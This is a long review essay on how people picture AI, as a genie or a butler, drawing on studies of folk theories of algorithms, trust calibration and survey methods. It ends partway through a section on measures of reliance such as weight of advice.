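# How people picture advanced AI, and how that affects whether they trust it the right amount

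## Mental models, trust and the two pictures of AI as genie and butler

A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a system is, how it works and what it will do. People form mental models of anything they operate, and they now form them of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by using chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Few users know in any detail how LLMs work, so they compare them to something familiar. The genie, who grants wishes, and the butler, who serves, both fit AI rather well. Whether such pictures lead people to trust AI more or less than it deserves is a question for psychology and engineering as much as for computer science. The same question arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least about as able as people across most intellectual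 work, but nearly all the evidence comes from people using chatbots and simpler systems.

The thermostat shows how a mental model differs from a folk theory and a metaphor. In 1986 Willett Kempton of Michigan State University studied what people believe about thermostats. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes the two rival explanations. Under the "feedback theory", a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Under the "valve theory", it works more like a tap, and turning it up lets more heat flow.

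"A thermostat is like a tap" is a metaphor. The valve theory is a folk theory, which is an informal explanation of how a technology works that users build from experience and hearsay. A mental model is what one person runs through in their head when using the thermostat, such as "If I set this to 25 instead of 20, the room will warm up faster." With a plain on-off heater, the room will actually warm up at the same speed and end up too hot. But people can be wrong about how a machine works and still handle it well. In some cases, Kempton's valve theorists used less energy than people with the better theory.

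Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, note that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding thermodynamics. A mental model must, however, let its owner simulate how a different input would change what the system does. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, treat a mental model as a functional blueprint and a folk theory as a broader, less mechanical set of guiding beliefs, which can include ideas about what the company behind the system wants.

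*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) defines a metaphor as a brief description attached to a system that suggests what the system does and what it intends. People who are told that a program is an "administrative assistant" will expect it to know their calendar but not recipes. Metaphors can also help researchers identify the folk theories behind them. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) gathered metaphors for Facebook's news feed and for Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. A further study of 1,547 people used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, to group the metaphors into folk theories.

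### Folk theories of the news feed

Much of the early work on folk theories of algorithms concerned Facebook's news feed, which shows each user some of their friends' posts and hides the rest. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, picked by quota to resemble the US population. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know that the feed left anything out. When these people missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. Some drew sadder conclusions. The feed had hidden every post by one user's friend, and the user had decided that the two of them weren't close.

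The researchers then used a tool they had built to show everyone the hidden posts, and wrote to them two to six months later. Thirty people answered, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some clicked "like" more sparingly, because they now thought that every like had consequences. Others clicked it more, to keep a friend's posts coming. These are self-reports, and the ten people who never wrote back may well have changed less. Still, a new belief about the mechanism seems to have led to new behaviour.

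Whether people knew the algorithm existed did not noticeably depend on how long they had been on Facebook or how many friends they had, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 40. The 15 who already knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest, and all 15 had posted stories and adjusted the feed's settings. If the pattern carries over to chatbots, someone could use one for years and keep a wrong picture of it, so long as they never probed it.

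Eslami and six co-authors went on to collect the theories. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) reports ten, from interviews with 40 users, and finds that people made plans based on their theories. Some theories are practical, such as the "Personal Engagement Theory", which holds that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Others give people nothing to act on. Holders of the "Eye of Providence Theory", as Quartz recounts, took Facebook to be powerful, perceptive and beyond anyone's understanding, which is close to the picture of AI as a genie. When the researchers asked participants how they would get control of their feeds, they drew on only two of the ten theories, and eight people could think of no way to do it.

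DeVito and colleagues studied where such theories come from by interviewing 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students, about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. Each participant arranged cards to show what decides who sees a post. Most (89%) drew on what they had noticed on the platform, and half combined that with things they had heard from friends or read in the media. They assembled their theories piecemeal, sometimes adding guesses about how the company makes money. The interviewers then gave participants cards with factors they hadn't mentioned, to see how they would respond. The researchers judged 60.7% of the theories malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when challenged. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct such beliefs, though people who give way in an interview may not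 think differently a month later.

These studies could not check whether people's theories were right, because platforms do not publish exactly how their feeds work. Popowski and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own algorithms. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, gave them some practice with feedback, and then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants scored 85% on algorithms that met three conditions and 54% on the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The conditions were that the idea behind the algorithm came readily to mind, that it was a single coherent idea, and that the algorithm applied it roughly as a person would.

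An algorithm's complexity hardly affected how well people predicted its rankings. They were good at predicting how an LLM would rank posts by writing quality, but bad at predicting a simple ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation. Only 11% of participants had a mental model that largely matched the algorithm, and nearly all of them were looking at algorithms that met all three conditions. Another 8% scored 80% or above with a model that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Many of the algorithms' rankings correlated closely with some other feature of the posts, so a person who relied on that feature could still predict well.

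The genie and the butler both meet the two easy conditions, because each is a familiar and coherent picture. The harder condition is that the AI system behaves as the picture suggests. Where it does not, people who rely on the picture may predict the system's behavior little better than chance.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A wrong picture of AI does harm when people act on it, and the standard terms for describing this come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is acting on the system's output. An observer can count reliance but has to infer trust or ask about it. The two often don't match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust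 it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice. So a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable the system is. People can trust or rely on a system too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. AI researchers usually use "overreliance" for following a system when it is wrong and "underreliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

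One person can trust the same system both too much and too little. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of someone's translation questions right and 55% of their questions about local tax rules, and this person expects it to be right about 75% of the time on any subject. Their trust matches the chatbot's average reliability across the two tasks, but it is 20 points too low for translation and 20 points too high for tax. As a result, they waste an evening checking correct translations and file a tax return without checking the chatbot's answers. Lee and See would say that this person's trust lacks functional specificity, because it applies to the system as a whole rather than to each thing it does.

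They name two further ways for trust to go wrong. Poor resolution means trust barely changes when capability changes a lot, as when a person rates a system 7 out of 10 at its worst and 8 at its best. Low temporal specificity means trust does not keep up with changes over time or between situations. This is a current problem with chatbots, since a company can replace the model behind one overnight.

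The basis for people's trust also matters. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). In trust between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill. The kind of machines they discuss have no goodwill, only their designers' intentions, but people readily attribute motives to a machine once it talks.

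People also trust by category. We trust an engineer we have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. This trust is fragile because people can lose it when an abnormal situation disrupts the role. Lee and See warned that people might put a polite computer in the wrong category and so expect the wrong abilities from it. They wrote this long before LLM chatbots, but it applies well to a machine that talks like a butler.

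### Genie and butler

People who picture AI as a genie believe it can deliver nearly anything they ask for, and that they don't need to understand how. People who picture it as a butler believe it is a capable, loyal servant that works out what they want and does it.

Software companies encourage both pictures. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps, and found that companies repeatedly presented AI as magic or as a dedicated assistant. Companies convey magic with sparkle icons and mauve gradients, and present AI as an all-purpose tool without mentioning its limits. The assistant has a name, or a job title such as "Copilot", and a line like Notion's "Whenever you need me". The collection leans towards apps the researchers use themselves. It is evidence of what companies suggest, but because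 the researchers studied screens rather than users, surveys would be needed to find out how often people describe AI as a genie or an assistant.

Set side by side, the two conceptions differ on four points:

| | Genie | Butler |
|---|---|---|
| How able the AI is | Nearly without limit, on any task | Very able, within what a good servant could do |
| How it reads a request | By the letter | By what the user meant |
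| Whose side it is on | Nobody's; it serves whoever makes the wish | The user's |
| Whose fault an error is | The user's, for wording the wish badly | The AI's, for misjudging what the user wanted |

The table is an analytic device, not a finding. It draws a sharp contrast between two loose ideas that people will blur in practice. Folk theories need not be consistent, and one person may well treat AI as a genie when making pictures and as a butler when answering email. The bottom row is the weakest, because Beignon and colleagues argue that the assistant story also shifts blame to the user, on the grounds that the user should have briefed the assistant properly.

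Two of the rows correspond to traits psychologists already measure, warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability). Khadpe and colleagues draw on research which holds that people judge one another mainly on these traits. A butler is high on both, while a genie is as competent as possible but its warmth is unknown.

People who picture AI as a genie assume it has no weak subjects, so they have no reason to trust it less on tax than on translation. The more strongly they hold this picture, the more likely they are to overrely on AI by following it when it is wrong, and the effect should be largest on the tasks where the AI is weakest. People who picture a butler should make a narrower range of mistakes, mainly by leaving out things they assume a good servant already knows. Heavier use alone would not confirm these predictions, since someone who follows the AI more when it is right may be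 using it well.

The starting theories conflict on how people react to an AI's errors. Under assimilation theory, as Khadpe and colleagues explain it, people bend what they experience towards what they expected, so someone who believes an AI is very able should partly overlook its mistakes. Under contrast theory, people judge by the gap between expectation and experience, so the same person should be harsh. The two pictures in the table also differ in whom people blame. Genie believers can blame their own wording, much as the Facebook users blamed their own scrolling, but butler believers have no such excuse. Butler believers should therefore lose more trust after an identical error than genie believers, who will reword the request and try again. A reasonable case can be made for the opposite result, since Lee and See cite evidence that trust is more robust when it rests on understanding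 someone's motives than when it rests on their performance alone, and people think they know the butler's motives.

The last prediction concerns alignment. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. People who picture a genie should expect an aligned AI to do exactly as told, and should see the danger in a careless wish, a worry that alignment theorists have also described in terms of genies. People who picture a butler should expect it to understand what they meant and take their side. Researchers can test this on the chatbots people use now, but for AGI they can only ask what people imagine. Refusals are an especially informative case, because an AI system that turns down a request in order to protect a third party may fit what people value very well, yet people who picture a butler should still be inclined to call it a bad servant.

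## How to find out what people believe about AI

To test whether people who picture AI as a genie rely on it too much, researchers first have to find out who pictures it that way. They mostly do this by interviewing people, asking them for a metaphor, giving them a list of answers to choose from, or having them rate how much of a mind AI has. The method matters because few people have ever had to explain how a chatbot works. They will answer anyway, but their answers will depend partly on how the question is worded.

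### Interviews and focus groups

A long conversation can turn up beliefs that a researcher would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. One Facebook user, for example, never saw a woman's posts in the news feed and concluded, roughly, that the two of them couldn't be close.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to collect folk theories of chatbots. The theories dealt with where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what it is like, and what users can expect of it. People had built them partly from their own use of chatbots and partly from comparisons with familiar objects, much as social media users had done. They had also picked up technical terms such as "machine learning" and worked out for themselves what these meant, which could lead to mistakes. Someone who takes "machine learning" literally might decide that the chatbot learns permanently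 from every correction they type, and so spend a lot of time correcting it. The study did find that people's theories shaped how they used chatbots.

An interviewer can also challenge an answer. DeVito and colleagues did this and learned that a theory stated as fact was only a guess. A questionnaire would have recorded it as a firm belief.

The main weakness of interviews is that people lack the words to describe how AI works. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From* and found that they had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information. They instead used words for what humans do, such as "thinking". Saying that a chatbot "thinks about" a question is therefore poor evidence that someone believes it has a mind, since people also say that a slow laptop is thinking. It helps to ask for a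 prediction instead, such as whether the chatbot would notice if the user gave it the wrong date. The answer shows what the person expects the chatbot to do, whatever words they use to describe it.

It can also be unclear which part of an AI product people are describing. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini have grown from chatbots into "ecosystems", and that researchers did not know how users thought these worked. Someone may have a decent picture of the chatbot but no picture of the other things attached to it.

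Interviews and focus groups also involve few people, and focus group participants hear one another's answers, so others can pick up one person's vivid comparison and repeat it. Both methods are good for finding out which beliefs exist, but not how common each one is.

### Asking for a metaphor

Researchers can collect thousands of metaphors because each one takes only a minute to write. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. They asked each person to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and told them that accuracy was not the point. The researchers lost four months of data to technical problems, which left 12 months with about 1,000 people in each.

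Some participants might have had a chatbot write their answer. To guard against this, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, asked ChatGPT the question 100 times, and threw out 276 answers that closely resembled one of ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

The researchers used a language model to turn each metaphor into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering algorithm, which found 50 clusters and left about a fifth of the metaphors outside all of them. They then merged the clusters by hand into 20 groups. For example, they merged a cluster about a chef combining ingredients with one about stringing ideas together and named the result "synthesizer". Finally, they put each leftover metaphor in the nearest group if it was similar enough, which left about 10%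 of the metaphors without a group.

These are 11 of the 20 groups:

| Group | Share of metaphors | Number | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | 1,233 | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | 1,187 | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | 1,029 | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | 941 | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | 886 | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | 858 | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | 498 | No clear change |
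| Teacher | 3% | 356 | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | 286 | Rose |
| God | 1% | 141 | Rose |
| Folklore figure | 1% | 78 | No clear change |

No single picture of AI dominates. Genies, gods and folklore figures together make up 6% of the metaphors, and assistants make up 8%. "No clear change" is only weak evidence that the shares stayed the same, because each trend is based on 12 monthly figures. With so few, the correlation between a group's share and time has to reach nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. The correlation for genies was 0.46, so their share may well have been rising.

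#### What people mean by "genie" and "assistant"

The genie group also contains wizards, fortune tellers and plain magic, while a fairy godmother who "grants all your wishes when you just ask" is grouped with the folklore figures. The size of the genie group is therefore not a count of people with the genie conception, and a researcher who wants that count would have to reread the answers in both groups.

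Cheng and colleagues read participants' explanations and found that people who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of its powers, which seemed to them magical in scope. One participant wrote that you just ask for something and AI does it "quickly and usually accurately". The danger of a badly worded wish seldom comes up, though it does appear in one published example, about the genie in *Aladdin*, which "does what it is told no matter the consequences". Another participant chose the genie because it can create both good and bad things, which is more a worry about what people might wish for than about how they word it.

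This matters for the four-row comparison of genie and butler in the previous section. The first row, on ability, describes what these people seem to have in mind. The second, on taking requests literally, comes from genie stories and alignment theorists, and most people who say "genie" may never have thought about it. If they haven't, there is much less reason to predict that they will blame their own wording when AI gets something wrong.

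The assistant group fits the butler conception no better. In the published examples, participants describe handing over tasks, and several are unimpressed with AI. One compared it to a "good to average personal assistant" that gets things right most of the time. Another chose a maid, and added that someone has to oversee AI and check its accuracy. These people pictured an employee they would supervise. The butler's special talent for working out what you want appears more clearly in the animal comparisons. One participant said AI is like a dog, because you train it and "it does what it thinks you want it to do". Another described a brilliant pet that wants to please you.

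The published examples are a small selection, so they can't show how common any of these views is. But the full dataset is public, so someone could count how many of the 941 assistants understand what their employer wants.

The prompt limits what this method can find. Participants were explaining how AI works, which invites comparisons to calculators and search engines. Nobody asked them whose side AI is on or what it does with an ambiguous request. Each person also gave only one metaphor, even if they held more than one picture. A follow-up question such as "Suppose you worded a request badly. What would the AI do?" would help with all of this.

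#### Scoring warmth, competence and human-likeness

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor automatically on how human, warm and competent it made AI sound. For human-likeness they used a language model that predicts missing words. If the metaphor is "AI is a teacher", the model compares how likely the sentence is to begin with "he" or "she" and how likely it is to begin with "it":

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

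A metaphor counts as human-like if it scores above zero. "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. The score measures how human the comparison is, but someone who calls AI a teacher because it "always has the answer" may not think it is human-like in any other way.

To measure a metaphor's warmth, the researchers used word lists from earlier psychological research. They averaged the embeddings of words associated with warmth and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness, which gives a direction from coldness to warmth. A metaphor's warmth score is how closely its embedding points in that direction, from −1 to 1. They measured competence in the same way.

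By these measures, the share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% over the period and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These changes fit the table, where teachers, friends and assistants became more common and computers and search engines less common. Every group had positive average scores for warmth and competence, except thieves (0.5% of metaphors, mostly complaints about plagiarism and lost jobs), which had a negative average for warmth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent.

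The evidence that warmth rose is more convincing than the evidence that people see AI as warm. The researchers' own examples of answers with positive warmth scores include "Shoddy thief", "It grinds my gears" and a remark that AI is a computer predicting the next word with no understanding, while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. Errors like these may cancel out in an average over a thousand people. But if "It grinds my gears" scores above zero, zero is probably not the point where warm turns into cold, so a positive average doesn't show that people see AI as warm. The 41% increase is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the size of a percentage increase depends on where zero is. The changing mix of metaphors does support the finding that warmth rose.

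#### Who uses which metaphor

In the main analysis, women and non-binary people named genies and robots more often than men did. Men more often named teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants named genies and gods more often, and white participants named search engines more often. People aged 18 to 37 were more likely than older people to say "genie" or "search engine" and less likely to say "friend".

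These differences should be read cautiously, especially the one for gender. In the paper's lists of the top three metaphors for eight combinations of race and gender, "genie" appears for white men and Asian men but for none of the four groups of women, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that women say it more. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because comparing 20 metaphors across gender, race and age makes 60 comparisons, and about three of those should look significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences exist. This evidence doesn't yet justify aiming a warning about genie thinking at women or at any ethnic group.

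Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but about two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and in most months fewer than 2% were 65 or over. Matching the population more closely might not solve the problem. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) ran the same survey on a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' attitudes to AI still differed substantially from those of the representative sample. People who do online studies for money presumably spend more time with computers than most. So the ranking of the metaphors is probably informative, but the finding that 4% of Americans picture AI as a genie is not a precise estimate.

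The metaphors are also more than two years old. The nearest recent equivalent is the Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 about which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten said chatbots or named a particular one, 8% mentioned robots and science fiction (including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*), 7% said images and videos, and 3% said search engines.

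Pew asked people for examples of AI rather than what AI resembles, so the two sets of percentages can't show a trend. "Chatbot" is also a fairly uninformative answer here, since one person may picture a chatbot as a genie and another as a calculator. Pew's result does show that many people will answer survey questions about "AI" with ChatGPT in mind, and some with the Terminator in mind, so researchers who care about the difference should name the system they are asking about.

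Pew also found that 51% of adults don't use chatbots, though 87% have heard at least a little about them. This means much of the public bases its picture of chatbots entirely on news, films and what other people say. A survey of users alone would miss these people, who may start using chatbots next.

### Choosing from a list

Closed questions, where people pick from a list of answers, are the best way to count how many people hold a belief the researcher already knows about. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and reported that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Respondents knew much less about how chatbots do this.

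One question was what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

The second answer is correct. With four options, a quarter of people would choose it by guessing, so the 28% may include many lucky guesses. The 45% is more informative because it is far above what guessing would produce. Using chatbots did not seem to help, since 27% of regular users gave the right answer and 44% chose the database. Long use of Facebook had not noticeably helped people discover its algorithm either.

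Thirty-nine percent knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes something up, while 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind. On this question, 52% of non-users and 49% of users were right, a gap too small to mean much given the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points.

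Mishra argues that people who believe AI looks up its answers in a database will trust it too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but these figures don't test it. A researcher would have to compare how often believers and non-believers accept a wrong answer. The right answer on the list is also incomplete, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched a chatbot do this has some reason to choose "looking up", even though the chatbot still composes its answer rather than retrieving it ready-made.

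Estimates of how common the look-up belief is depend heavily on the method. In the metaphor study, search engines and libraries together made up 14% of the answers. When the Searchlight survey put "looking up the exact answer in a database" on a list, 45% chose it. The two samples differ, but the wording must account for some of the gap. Reading the option probably persuaded many people who had no prior view and would never have thought of a database themselves. A list without "I don't know" forces those people to pick something. It therefore makes sense to ask open questions before closed ones, so that the list can't influence the metaphors people give.

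Question order can also affect answers in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues asked people for a metaphor for AI before asking how much they trusted it, and they acknowledge that the metaphor may have influenced the answers on trust. A researcher who wants to know whether metaphor and trust are related could ask half the participants for the metaphor first and the other half about trust first.

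Surveys often ask people how much they know about AI instead of testing their knowledge, which is a poor substitute. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in the same month as the Searchlight survey, 62% of US adults said they understood what AI is a great deal or a fair amount. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question in March 2026, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. People may reasonably feel they understand what AI is without knowing how it produces a sentence. But anyone who used these self-ratings to decide who needs an explanation would miss many people who believe AI looks up its answers in a database.

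Vocabulary tests can make people look more ignorant than they are. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew what "LLM" stands for. Someone who has never seen the abbreviation can still have an excellent sense of what a chatbot gets wrong.

None of these closed questions tests whether people can predict what a chatbot will do. A person could repeat the slogan "it guesses the next word" without knowing that a chatbot is more likely to invent an obscure legal citation than to get the capital of France wrong. Researchers could adapt the prediction test that Popowski and colleagues used on feed algorithms by showing people a set of questions, asking which ones the chatbot will get right, and then giving the chatbot those questions. This would take more work than a poll, but it would reveal beliefs that people can't put into words, and their predictions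 could be checked against the chatbot's answers.

### Rating how much of a mind AI has

The last method is to ask people to what extent they think AI has mental abilities. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) ran the nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans in 2021 and 2023, and report the results in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* Participants rated AI's mental capacities on scales from 0 to 100, and rated large language models separately. When asked whether any existing AI is sentient, 18.8% said yes.

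A scale can show differences that a yes-or-no question would hide. One person might rate an AI 80 for reasoning and 10 for feeling, picturing something like a calculator, while another might rate it 80 for both, picturing something closer to a colleague. Asking people to rate LLMs separately also avoids some of the confusion over what they mean by "AI".

The scale has no agreed units, though, so one person's 40 may be another's 60. Wording is also a problem, as it is in interviews, because people who say that a chatbot "thinks" for lack of a better verb will also give it a high rating for thinking. People's ratings also don't always match how they behave. Cheng and colleagues used metaphors partly because of research showing that people treat computers as social beings without realising that they see them as human-like.

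Ratings of mental capacity are too indirect to distinguish people who picture AI as a genie from people who picture it as a butler. Both groups picture an AI with a mind, but they differ on what it wants and how it interprets instructions. Someone could rate an AI 100 on every capacity and still think it is on nobody's side.

### What people believe about AGI

Nearly all of this evidence is about present-day AI, mostly chatbots. Several surveys have covered AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, but they mainly asked when it will arrive and whether it will be good or bad.

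The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published one of the earliest public surveys about AI in 2019. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defined the term for 2,000 Americans as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 54%, and by 2068 at 88%. GovAI's combined forecast from all the respondents reached a 50% chance in 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given 2061, though for a stricter definition.

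Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave nearly the same answer for 2028 (50%), so the public's early date is not good evidence of ignorance. Forecasters' expectations have also moved much closer to the public's. By 2025 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2031. But people who have no idea often say "about 50%", so a median of 54% may partly reflect respondents who didn't know.

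GovAI found that 31% of respondents supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it. 34% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and possibly lead to human extinction. More than a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% said they didn't know. But someone could expect harm because the machines will obey bad people, because they will obey good people too literally, or because they won't obey anyone. The first two are worries about a genie and the third is closer to the Terminator, but answers to this question don't show which worry a person has.

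Survey answers can be strange when the terms are left undefined. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that respondents, who were given no definitions, gave median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Experts mostly use "AGI" for an AI that is at least roughly human-level, so a three-year gap between the two makes little sense on their usage. Sentience Institute takes the answers to mean that people expect AI to become general first and human-level soon after. That is possible, but people who had never heard of "artificial general intelligence" may have thought it sounded less impressive than human-level AI, and therefore nearer.

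A Swedish survey produced a similar puzzle, even though its questions described what they were asking about. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports 1,026 replies from a random sample of adults, collected between June and October 2024, with a response rate of about a quarter. Only 28.4% believed that AI would lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, but 33.9% believed it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. If those percentages come from roughly the same people, at least one in twenty believed AI would lead to uncontrollable superintelligence but not to machines that could do every job as well as humans.

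These answers may be consistent. "All types of jobs" includes nursing, plumbing and the priesthood, and an AI might outwit humanity without being able to fix a tap. People who picture superintelligence as a hostile computer in a film have no reason to think it would be good at plumbing. If that is what they have in mind, they are picturing a different machine for each question, and neither is quite what a researcher means by AGI.

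The Swedish and American results also differ widely. The median American in GovAI's survey gave better-than-even odds of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, while most Swedes surveyed six years later said human-level AI would never happen. Nationality may explain some of this, but the questions also differed. GovAI asked for a probability about "almost all" economically relevant tasks, while Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people to choose between "will" and "will not" for all types of jobs. If wording might account for such a large difference, the answers probably don't come from settled beliefs.

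There is very little evidence on how lay people picture AGI. These surveys give some idea of when people expect it and how much they fear it, though the numbers depend heavily on the question. They show almost nothing about what people think an AGI would do when given an instruction. Some of the metaphors Cheng and colleagues collected are clearly about the future, including one that compares AI to the Antichrist, at first our friend and later our overlord. But those participants were answering a question about AI in general, and nobody has separated the answers about the future from the answers about ChatGPT.

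People may not carry their picture of chatbots over to AGI. A person who treats today's chatbot as a mediocre assistant might imagine AGI as a better assistant, or as something from a film, unrelated to the chatbot. To find out, a researcher could ask the same people to complete two sentences, one about the chatbot they use and one about a future AI that can do almost any job as well as a person. The researcher could then describe a badly worded request and ask what each system would do with it.

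## How to measure whether reliance matches reliability

Someone who pictures AI as a genie may still check everything it tells them. To find out whether they rely on it too much, a researcher has to compare what they do with what the AI gets right.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust the AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. People who gave higher ratings were slightly more likely to accept the AI's advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. You therefore can't tell from a high score whether someone trusts the AI too much.

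Trust scores also only partly predict behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, the correlation between trust and following the AI's recommendations was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they relied heavily on AI despite trusting it little. They complained that it was "terrible at math" but used it at two in the morning because they had no other option. They trusted human experts more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent.

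Preferences can mislead in the same way. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour in tasks with incentives, even though they liked the AI's advice better.

### Answer, advice, answer again

The usual experiment comes from research on how people take advice from one another. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the participant followed the AI or would have said the same thing anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of design.

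Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The researchers paid 12 cents for every correct answer and gave no feedback during the task. Half the participants saw only an AI's verdict, and the rest also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them enough errors to study.

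Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. They may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their participants took so little of the AI's good advice. The design also differs from ordinary use, since few people who use a chatbot at home write down their own answer first.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate reliance without asking people for a first answer, by comparing people who see the advice with a control group who don't. Suppose 40% of the control group get a question right, and 70% of those who see correct advice do. The advice could have raised the figure by 60 points and raised it by 30, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This method gives a rate for the group, but it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

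Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants the correct answers during a study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow assistants that had always been right 67% of the time and assistants that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. A study that gives feedback therefore measures how well people can learn from information that chatbot users seldom get.

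### What each measure hides

The **agreement rate** is the share of questions on which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It includes cases where the person reached the same answer on their own, and it doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

The **switching rate** is the share of questions on which the person drops their first answer for the AI's. Some researchers divide by all questions, and others only by those on which the person and the AI disagreed, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. The rate doesn't count coincidental agreement as reliance, but it counts switches to wrong answers the same as switches to right ones.

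**Weight of advice** is for numerical answers, where people can move part of the way:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

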